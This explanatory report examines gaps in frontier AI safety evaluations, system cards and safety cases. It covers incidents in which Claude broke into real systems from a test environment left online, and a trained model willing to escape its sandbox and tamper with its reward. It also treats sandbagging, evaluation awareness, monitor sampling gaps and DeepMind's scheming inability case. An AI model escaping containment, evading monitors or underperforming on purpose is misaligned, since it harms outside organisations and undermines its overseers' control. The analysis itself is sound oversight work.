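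Somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake, so Claude did not have to break out of anything. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, which Anthropic thinks may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic still counts the incidents partly as alignment failures, because the models were willing to take harmful actions on the real internet to solve an exercise.

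These figures can't simply be turned into a rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the 141,006 runs are those in which Claude *could have* got online, including runs in which it never did. thezvi mistakenly treated the figure as the number of times the internet had been open. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Representative Casar, members of the US Congress complained that Anthropic had not fully answered their questions about which period, models and kinds of test the review covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. Without those answers, nobody outside the company can work out how often such incidents happen.

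thezvi's larger point holds up better. Anthropic argues in its August Risk Report that it would probably notice if its models were seriously misbehaving, yet it didn't notice these incidents until a competitor's disclosure made it look. The security blogger's post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* suggests why. Anthropic's automated monitors check all of some kinds of internal traffic but only a small sample of others, and according to the blogger, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the monitors sample exchanges independently at that rate, a run of 100 exchanges has only about an 18% chance of having even one of them checked, and that one may look harmless.

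### Excluded, assumed safe or not considered

Neither company seems to have declared that harm from a test environment was outside its safety argument. Both assumed their tests were isolated, but the assumptions failed in different ways. The companies also treated testing differently in their documents.

OpenAI had at least built a sealed sandbox, but its agents got past it. Its framework nearly left testing before release out of scope, because a model with High hacking ability needed the prescribed safeguards only before release, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. A reader could have inferred that testing a model rated High depended on some other protection.

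Anthropic has since admitted that it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of another company's test environment. The edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July has a table of thresholds and safeguards that lists testing as a source of evidence about models. The table omits safeguards for the environments where outside partners run the tests, though Anthropic assumed in practice that these environments were isolated.

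The omission also affected the company's security work. In April Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It also maintains that its "internal security posture" did not contribute to the incidents, because they occurred in a third party's environment. Both statements can be true, but the second is true only because Anthropic does not count third-party environments as "internal". For the organisations that Claude broke into, the breach was the same whichever company had misconfigured the sandbox.

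In its test later that month, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the models internet access, so the safety argument never depended on isolation. It must have relied on the models keeping to the exercise, or on someone stopping them if they didn't. Anthropic attributes its higher misalignment rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", a phrase broad enough to cover the other break-ins as well as the British test.

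There is a reasonable case for leaving tests out of the release rules. Developers need to know how good a model is at hacking before they release it, and testers can't measure that if the rules require safeguards during testing that make the model refuse.

But that argument supports different safeguards, not fewer. A hacking test is in some ways more dangerous than ordinary use. The testers have reduced the model's safeguards, the task rewards persistence and working around obstacles, and the same test may run thousands of times. Anthropic now gives these reasons for expecting such behaviour more in hacking tests than elsewhere. It has asked outside testers to take precautions, including checking before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.

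Google leaves further development out of both sets of deployment safeguards, but this work can also make a model dangerous before anyone uses it. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating could earn rewards. In later simulations, it was willing to break out of its sandbox, attack other organisations' systems and tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

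All of those attacks were simulated, and Anthropic had deliberately chosen flawed environments, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a model. Anthropic only suspects that leftover flaws of this kind contributed to the July incidents. However, during a freeze on changes that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the training environments it was using for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

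### The contractor platforms

Anthropic's August Risk Report also disclosed a gap unrelated to hacking. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate their answers, and it uses this feedback in its work on them. In May 2025, it first released a model with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on any of the contractor traffic until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the report at length.

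A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. Vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", its label for people who might try to make known weapons. It adds in a footnote that before April 2026 someone with that aim could probably have got a job at a vendor as a red-teamer, a tester who tries to get harmful answers from a model.

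In its first Risk Report, published in February while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. It now admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has corrected the rating for that period to low. The rating changed because Anthropic redrew the system to include 50,000 people it had previously left out, not because the models had changed.

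Anthropic omitted contractors without telling readers they were out of scope, so nobody outside could ask who was monitoring them. A declared exclusion of "vendor platforms" would have been easy to challenge, and even a junior employee might have wondered whether the classifiers were on.

The current wording of Anthropic's policy suggests how such a group can be overlooked. For known weapons, the policy recommends that the industry show that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through "product surfaces" or through theft of a model's weights. A contractor on a feedback platform fits neither route well, because the platform is not a product and the contractor hasn't stolen anything. The policy mentions contractors, and internal tools with fewer restrictions than products, but only at the much higher threshold for automated research.

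To assess how much harm the gap could have done, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the retained conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 from other deliberate red-teaming. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated work.

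The review is fairly good evidence about the ordinary contractors. It is weaker evidence about the red-teamers, although Anthropic had named red-teaming as the job a dangerous person would probably have sought. If 30 of the 378 transcripts contain no misuse, the usual 95% limit still allows for misuse in nearly a tenth of the 378, or about 35. Short conversations are only partly reassuring, because the figures work out at an average of 2,660 exchanges per person over the eleven months, and a contractor could have returned to a subject many times without having one long conversation about it.

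None of this is evidence that anyone did. But after finding that its first attempt had missed a large group of users, Anthropic sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Nuclear analysts would call this completeness uncertainty.

In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Although this was part of its own system, Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April, which it then confirmed. It cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody reached the model's weights or customers' data.

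### Whether the EU AI Act covers testing

Article 2(8) of the European Union's AI Act excludes research, testing and development involving AI systems or models before a company puts them on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the July tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

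The argument is strongest when the developer has not yet released the tested model in any form. The exclusion fits less well when the company already sells the model, even if the tested copy has fewer safeguards than the version on sale.

Under the same article of the Act, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant their tests to stay inside a simulation, so on a narrow reading they were never testing in the real world, whatever their agents did. On a broader reading, a test becomes a real-world test when it reaches another company's live systems. The narrow reading has the odd result that the exclusion would cover a developer who carelessly leaves a sandbox open but not one who openly arranges a supervised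 trial.

Another part of the Act, Article 55, suggests that the exemption is not complete. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the *development* of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The mention of development is hard to explain if everything before a model goes on the market is exempt, although a company could reply that the duty begins only once that model is on the market.

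The European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers on 2 August 2026, after the July break-ins. Providers' underlying duties had begun to apply a year earlier. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. To find either company in breach, the Commission would probably have to decide whether a test still counts as research once it has unintentionally left the laboratory.

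## What System cards say was not tested

Most of what outsiders know about a model's dangerous abilities comes from its system card. If a card reports no alarming result for some danger, the developer may have tested thoroughly and found little, run a test that settled nothing, run no test, or decided that the danger was outside the card's scope. These cases look much the same to a reader, but they need different responses. The developer can run a missing test but has to redesign an inconclusive one. If it decided the danger was out of scope, the dispute is about what the card should cover.

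All three appear in Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The inconclusive result came from a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. A "helpful-only" copy, which has no safeguards, scored within the range for Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. (The tiers belong to a separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with European and Californian law.) Anthropic drew no conclusion because the test "appears saturated", meaning that it is too easy to measure further gains, and because the targets were simulated people.

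The card's weapons tests largely exclude smaller attacks. Anthropic mainly studies whether a model could help someone through the many steps needed for a chemical or biological catastrophe, rather than whether a single answer could help a poisoner kill a few people. The card also reports tests of how the model responds to harmful requests, so smaller attacks are not necessarily a blind spot.

Anthropic does not currently evaluate the danger of automated research outside AI, for instance in weapons development. The system card concludes that the company's threat model for automated research is "not applicable to Mythos 5.1" because AI has not doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic and the model is not close to replacing the company's researchers. Neither reason concerns weapons research, but someone who reads "not applicable" could easily think Anthropic had checked for this danger too.

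Phrases such as "did not find" cause similar confusion. Anthropic reports that it found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) when it monitored internal use. It did find the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean almost 1,000 cases in every ten million. That figure also excludes anything the monitors did not check.

Google's cards use the heading "Known Limitations" for faults in the product. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* includes made-up answers and slow responses in this section, and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for more. A reader looking for gaps in the safety tests could mistake this section for a list of them.

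### Limits in the 2026 cards

The table below sorts limits from the cards for Mythos 5.1, its successor Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The entry for that model comes from passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the card two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

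| Kind of limit | Model | What the developer discloses | Reason given | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain not tested | Mythos 5.1 | Only AI research counts towards the automated research threshold | In the policy: AI research is easier to assess | Tests of research in other fields |
| Tools | Mythos 5.2 | Teams in a research exercise had "significant operational issues" | Products and tools, not necessarily the model | A repeat with working tools |
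| Languages | Mythos 5.1 | "Output quality varies by language" | None beside the statement | Safety tests in the weaker languages |
| Different version tested | Mythos 5.1 | Experts and some automated tests used an earlier helpful-only copy | Refusals would hide what the model can do | A repeat on a helpful-only copy of the final model |
| Ambiguous refusals | GPT-6 Astra | Refusals count as successes in ability tests | A model that refuses may still be capable | Tests on a copy that does not refuse |
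| Test too easy | Mythos 5.1 | The influence test "appears saturated" | Scores no longer register gains, and the targets are simulated | A harder test with human participants |
| Doubtful measure | Mythos 5.1 | Scores on a DNA test may not show whether a design would work | The grading can pass useless designs and reject valid ones | More reliable grading |
| Model may recognise tests | GPT-6 Astra | A lack of observed failures does not prove reliability | Some failures remain, the model shows awareness of tests, and monitoring has limits | Evidence from real use, and tests the model cannot recognise |
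| Details withheld | Mythos 5.1 | The card relies on a redacted Risk Report | In the policy: to protect training methods and partners | Outside review of the full text |

Anthropic and OpenAI usually explain why they didn't test something, but they seldom state a remedy for the omission, so most entries in the table's last column are inferences from their reasons. Without a stated remedy, a reader of the next system card can't easily tell whether the company has addressed the omission.

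### Refusals and substitute models

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may decline a test question it could answer, which makes it look less capable than it is. Anthropic therefore used an earlier helpful-only copy of Mythos 5.1 for its expert tests and for several scores on known biological weapons. Anthropic calls this copy representative, although it still sometimes refused. If the model gained relevant skills later in training, these tests would have missed them.

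The card is inconsistent about which model the experts tested. In the summary of its findings, Anthropic writes that "All the evaluations in this section were run on the final snapshot", but two pages later it describes the earlier copy that the experts used. Anyone who reads only the summary will think they tested the final snapshot.

OpenAI counts refusals as successes, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, refuses 25 and fails 15, OpenAI's method gives it 85%, while counting refusals as failures would give it 60%. The higher figure is more cautious for deciding whether the model is dangerous, but less useful for comparing two models, because a model that refuses more can look more capable. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible but objects that the system card does not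 distinguish it from a purely technical one.

### When a score stops being informative

A test can stop being reassuring long before a model gets every answer right. On a virology test with images, experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic had recently updated the test to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version, 0.59 to 0.56, but lower on the new one, 0.55 to 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful. The test still shows that all these models beat the average expert, but it can't rank them reliably.

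Mythos 5.1 also passed the 0.80 mark on two long virology tasks, scoring 0.81 and 0.87. It stayed below the mark for concern on only one of Anthropic's three automated evaluations for known biological weapons, the DNA test. In that test, the model designs DNA fragments that could assemble into a dangerous virus while evading the checks of companies that make DNA to order. It met all five criteria for one of ten viruses, and the lower of two concern levels requires all ten. Anthropic intends to drop this test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work. That counts in the company's favour because the result was reassuring. Nobody should close this gap by testing the designs in a laboratory, since that could mean making the dangerous virus.

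Anthropic cannot say with full confidence that Mythos 5.1 has crossed the threshold for known weapons, but it applies the safeguards as if the model had. An inconclusive test therefore matters much less, because the company already assumes the worse result.

The threshold for new weapons is a harder case, because Anthropic concludes that the model falls short of it. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work in the exercise without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but asked what higher number would have meant that it had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide such questions.

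Mowshowitz disputes another conclusion, that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold for automated research. METR had just estimated that AI research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly up to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. METR's figure may not measure exactly the same thing, since Anthropic distinguishes progress from researchers' productivity. But if the two are comparable, METR's range extends from below the threshold to well above it, so the result is inconclusive and "not crossed" is too confident.

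All the automated weapons tests listed in the Mythos 5.1 card are biological, though Anthropic does not present this as a limit. The card's evidence on chemical weapons therefore comes from people. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero out of four. The exercise for Mythos 5.2 included a scenario about rare earths, which may be an attempt to test chemistry more fully.

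### Models that recognise tests

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model knew it was being tested. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and expanded the alignment section six days later. The change log includes the caveat that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI also clarified which tests it had constructed after training, since a model may do well on a test simply because its training included something similar.

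Martino Lena notes that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main protection. Some of the evidence for that alignment comes from the tests that OpenAI warned readers not to rely on too heavily.

OpenAI also reports "verbalized metagaming", its term for written reasoning in which a model considers the grade or reward it will get. This measure misses any such reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

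Google DeepMind summarises its evaluations in model cards and publishes the full results in separate safety reports. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The section takes up less than a page, compared with about five for the assessment against Google's main threshold. Its placement at least connects the doubt about deliberate underperformance to the results it could undermine.

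### Missing, late and partial cards

Google announced another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it the company's strongest model, with state-of-the-art hacking and defence skills. In late November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon, although Google had updated another entry on 5 November. Google may have published a card elsewhere or covered Carbon in another document. Its framework normally requires a full assessment before release, so the missing card does not mean the model went untested.

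Google faced complaints in 2025 after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model and that a card was "forthcoming", but a week later Fortune (2025) still found none. The card Google eventually published lacked key results, including details of attempts to get bioweapon instructions out of the model. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had run the relevant tests and not published the results, or had not run them. Bankston, an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune, suggested that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until the model's full release.

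Google was calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview" at the time. Its list of cards similarly has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote in which the company explains that it released the model as experimental. Such a label means the product is unfinished, but people outside Google could still use it.

A developer can also publish a system card on time but run fewer tests for it. Anthropic may skip expensive work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, for models that do not advance the frontier, because it expects that the results would not change its risk assessment. This saves effort when a model is weaker at every task, but a model that is no better overall may still be better at one dangerous task.

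Such judgements also depend on the earlier model's assessment being right. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the new model with Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk, and found no new concerning properties. In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating for alignment risk to low.

Readers of a system card may not notice which outside testers are missing. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic thanks its testers and describes their work. But according to Martino Lena, it did not give the UK AI Security Institute access before release. This may be partly because Anthropic had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the July incidents. The Mythos 5.2 card includes a section on the Institute's testing, so the gap lasted about ten weeks.

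Models that stay inside a company usually get no system card. Anthropic publishes cards alongside releases, and Axios reported in August that the company had no plan to release a stronger model known as "Model 2". Internal models can still appear in Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 card that each Risk Report "covers all of our models at the time of publication", but its policy lets it leave out internal models it does not consider significantly riskier than earlier ones. A reader who relied on the card could wrongly assume that Anthropic had published an assessment of every internal model.

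### Scores and reporting rules

Comparisons of system cards have mostly measured how much developers disclose about the tests they ran. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared seven developers. For biological and chemical risks, it listed more than ten tests and a high level of detail for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a moderate level of detail for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "None" for DeepSeek's R1. The November edition also recorded test methods, such as the tools a model had and the human or AI scores used for comparison.

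These results are dated, but the format has a weakness that would matter for newer models too. "None" could mean that DeepSeek ran no tests or that it published none. A developer that admitted skipping a test could get the same entry as one that said nothing.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* comes closer to assessing disclosed limits. It examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether a reader can trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a link is missing, even a detailed and candid card may give the reader only a summary of the company's judgement. Eight documents are too few to rank the industry, and several describe models that are now old.

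The law is more specific about safety frameworks than about gaps in system cards. METR (2025) compared the framework elements from California's Senate Bill 53 with those from the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. The Californian law also requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require them to list the tests they skipped.

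The Code asks developers to justify some decisions, such as the level of risk they accept, but Martino Lena argues that it lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers must make such judgements. Each developer would record what it decided at each point and why, but would remain free to choose. The Office could then see that OpenAI counts refusals as successes while Anthropic tests a helpful-only copy, and ask both companies how much this choice changes their results.

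## Safety cases that rest on what a model cannot do

Test results like those in a system card matter most when a developer uses them to claim that a model is incapable of something. In an inability argument, the developer names an ability that serious harm would require, tests the model for it, and concludes that a model without it is safe enough. Barrett and colleagues contrast this kind of safety case with control arguments, in which the developer accepts that the model could cause harm but shows that safeguards would stop it, and trustworthiness arguments, in which the developer shows that the model would not try to cause harm.

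Inability arguments are attractive because the developer only has to find out what a model can do, not what it is trying to do. But when a developer names an ability that harm would require, the argument excludes every route to harm that doesn't need that ability. A guard who argues that a house is safe because the local burglar can't pick locks has excluded open windows. This kind of exclusion is easy to miss because the developer presents it as a fact about how harm happens rather than as a limit on the argument's scope.

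### Stealth and situational awareness

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows what it is and where it is running, and can use that knowledge.
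2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both steps are true. DeepMind supported the first step with published research and its own threat models, and the second with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test required the model to hide its own subversive actions, and another required it to slip forbidden content past a monitoring system. In most of the awareness tests, the model had to infer that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file.

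The tests bear only on the second step, but much of the risk can lie in the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that the model has enough stealth after all and a 10% chance that it has enough awareness. If these chances are independent, the model has both abilities with a probability of 0.5%. Now add a 10% chance that the first step is wrong and either ability would be enough on its own. The probability that the model has what it needs becomes:

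(0.9 × 0.005) + (0.1 × 0.145) = 0.019

That is 1.9%, nearly four times as much, and about three quarters of it comes from doubt about the first step. If severe harm can occur without either ability, the tests are irrelevant to it.

### What the outside reviewers found

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument, each working about one day a week for three months. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published the results in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Bloomfield had created with John Rushby. It requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion.

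Reviewers using the method search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. The developer has to answer each defeater or, if it is minor enough, assess the risk it leaves and have somebody accept that risk. Until then, the challenged claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim.

DeepMind's case did not meet this standard. The reviewers list 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted ten of them, for example that a model might act too fast for people to intervene. It called these ten important but maintained that its case would hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

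Several of the reviewers' objections were about scope:

| What the reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| A definition of severe harm | None in the case; in another paper, DeepMind left the exact threshold to society |
| The kinds of risk covered | Unclear whether these include mistakes, or a person misusing a model that is also scheming |
| A description of the system | Little about the tools, memory and monitors around the model |
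| The setting | "Internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| A period of validity | Immediate successors within four months, but no event or test result that would end it sooner |

The missing description of the system matters because DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a working AI agent, in which the model was only one of eleven components. The software around a model can give it some situational awareness by providing information about where it is running and what permissions it has. The software can also link many harmless-looking actions into a harmful sequence, so that each step attracts little attention. A model that failed DeepMind's tests might therefore come closer to having both abilities once Google's staff use it.

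DeepMind's headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was also broader than its argument and did not mention scheming. Phuong clarified the intended meaning before the review began, and the reviewers came to understand that the breadth was deliberate. DeepMind assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. That makes the case partly a control argument, although DeepMind described it as an inability argument and never explained what the oversight involved in practice.

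The reviewers judged the case strictly, by the standards for a decision to deploy a model, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the company's later framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. If the case was only a research paper, it could reasonably leave some terms open. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning and doubts more explicitly than most developers do. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review includes no reply from the company.

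### Do CrowdStrike and Knight Capital refute the argument?

DeepMind supported its claim about stealth by arguing that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that such oversight had worked in the past.

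The reviewers offered two main counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the cost at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Nobody at either company had to hide anything, because the ordinary checks failed.

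DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, which falls short of that threshold. CrowdStrike's outage meets the definition, and it is a counterexample to DeepMind's claim about employees as worded.

It is less convincing against the narrower claim about scheming, because the outage shows that a dangerous change got past the checks once, not that a saboteur could get one past them at will. If checks stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous changes, a model that submits 1,000 of them has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, but staff would catch nearly all the others and would presumably become suspicious. To keep trying, the model would have to make its sabotage look like honest mistakes. That takes some stealth, though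 perhaps much less than the best humans have.

Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only briefly, is a better counterexample. The French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008, well above the reviewers' threshold, after a junior trader under ordinary oversight deliberately made and hid unauthorised bets. But the loss depended on concealment, so the case supports DeepMind's view that stealth matters. It counts against DeepMind only if the trader's methods fell short of "top human-level" stealth, a term DeepMind did not define precisely.

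Even if severe harm doesn't require much stealth, DeepMind's conclusion could still hold, because a scheming model might still need situational awareness. The case would then rest entirely on the eleven awareness tests. Nine of them involve changing a configuration file, so there are only about three distinct tests. The reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate evidence that the model does not reliably behave in the ways tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks the awareness that would matter in use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose, which would produce the same results.

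The reviewers also described routes to harm that require neither stealth nor awareness. In one, a safety researcher testing an agent in a sandbox accidentally gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent must be able to hack and plan, while stealth and awareness are helpful but not required. The reviewers called this moderately plausible in April. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed Claude's break-ins from a test environment that somebody had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

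Those break-ins reveal a problem with treating poor situational awareness as a protection. Claude may have doubted that its targets were real, and a model that understood its situation better might have stopped. The break-ins do not show that DeepMind was wrong about Gemini, because they involved another company's models and fell far short of severe harm.

### Danger short of full automation

Anthropic also used an inability argument in its February Risk Report. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not close to fully automating the work needed for research in key fields, and considered this enough to rate the risk from automated research as low for now.

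METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that the danger could arrive before full automation. AI progress could speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the overall direction. Anthropic excluded this situation without declaring it out of scope, because it chose full automation as the ability to rule out.

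The objection has become more pressing since METR made it. In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By November, METR estimated the speedup at about 1.9 times. People were still directing the research, so a test for full automation would not have detected this change.

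METR also questioned Anthropic's use of AI research as an early proxy for other fields. It thought the proxy was probably sound but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison between models and human experts in each dangerous field. Without that argument, readers can infer little about weapons research from a result about AI research.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models. The key question was whether modest improvements to the software around Opus 4.6 could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40%, which is not a very low risk.

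Five participants first gave a higher answer. Three thought such a replacement likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, so METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Still, following up on just the worrying answers can only make a survey's results more reassuring.

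METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. It disagreed with Anthropic about whether the published evidence was enough to show that the risk was that low.

Anthropic stated in its 2025 pilot report that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale with possibly weaker safeguards. It left that statement out of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR noticed the omission and, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), asked Anthropic to restore the statement, because Anthropic's argument about sabotage inside other AI companies would be much weaker if the assumption were false. Anthropic expected some rival developers to use the model, so the assumption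 may no longer have been safe to make. Readers of the new report alone could not have known that the argument had depended on this assumption.

METR also objected that Anthropic had "assumed away" a threat by limiting its overall assessment to use inside the company. A harmful pattern of behaviour might spread between copies of Claude outside Anthropic and then enter the company. Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped this objection and seven others, but not the one about rival developers.

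### The Nimrod safety case

METR relied on Opus 4.6's public record, which is a reasonable kind of evidence. But a good record can also lead people to think they don't need to look for hazards, and this belief contributed to the loss of a British military aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the government's inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry's report quoted in the London Review of Books.

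BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Nobody had put these hazards out of scope or finished analysing them, so they were neither exclusions nor residual risks. The people involved carried on because of a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years. In a later speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Haddon-Cave described the result as a great deal of paper declaring the aircraft safe when it "manifestly was not".

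The 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part in the fire. The fleet had therefore flown with all three flaws for about 17 years, and several earlier incidents should have been a warning. Flying safely for that long shows that a fatal combination of leak and hot pipe is rare, but not that the design prevents it.

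DeepMind also recorded doubts, left them unresolved and stated its conclusion anyway. However, DeepMind published its doubts and ran serious tests, while Haddon-Cave found the Nimrod work "riddled with errors". Under Assurance 2.0, neither team could have claimed its system was safe until it had dealt with the open items or somebody had explicitly accepted the remaining risk.

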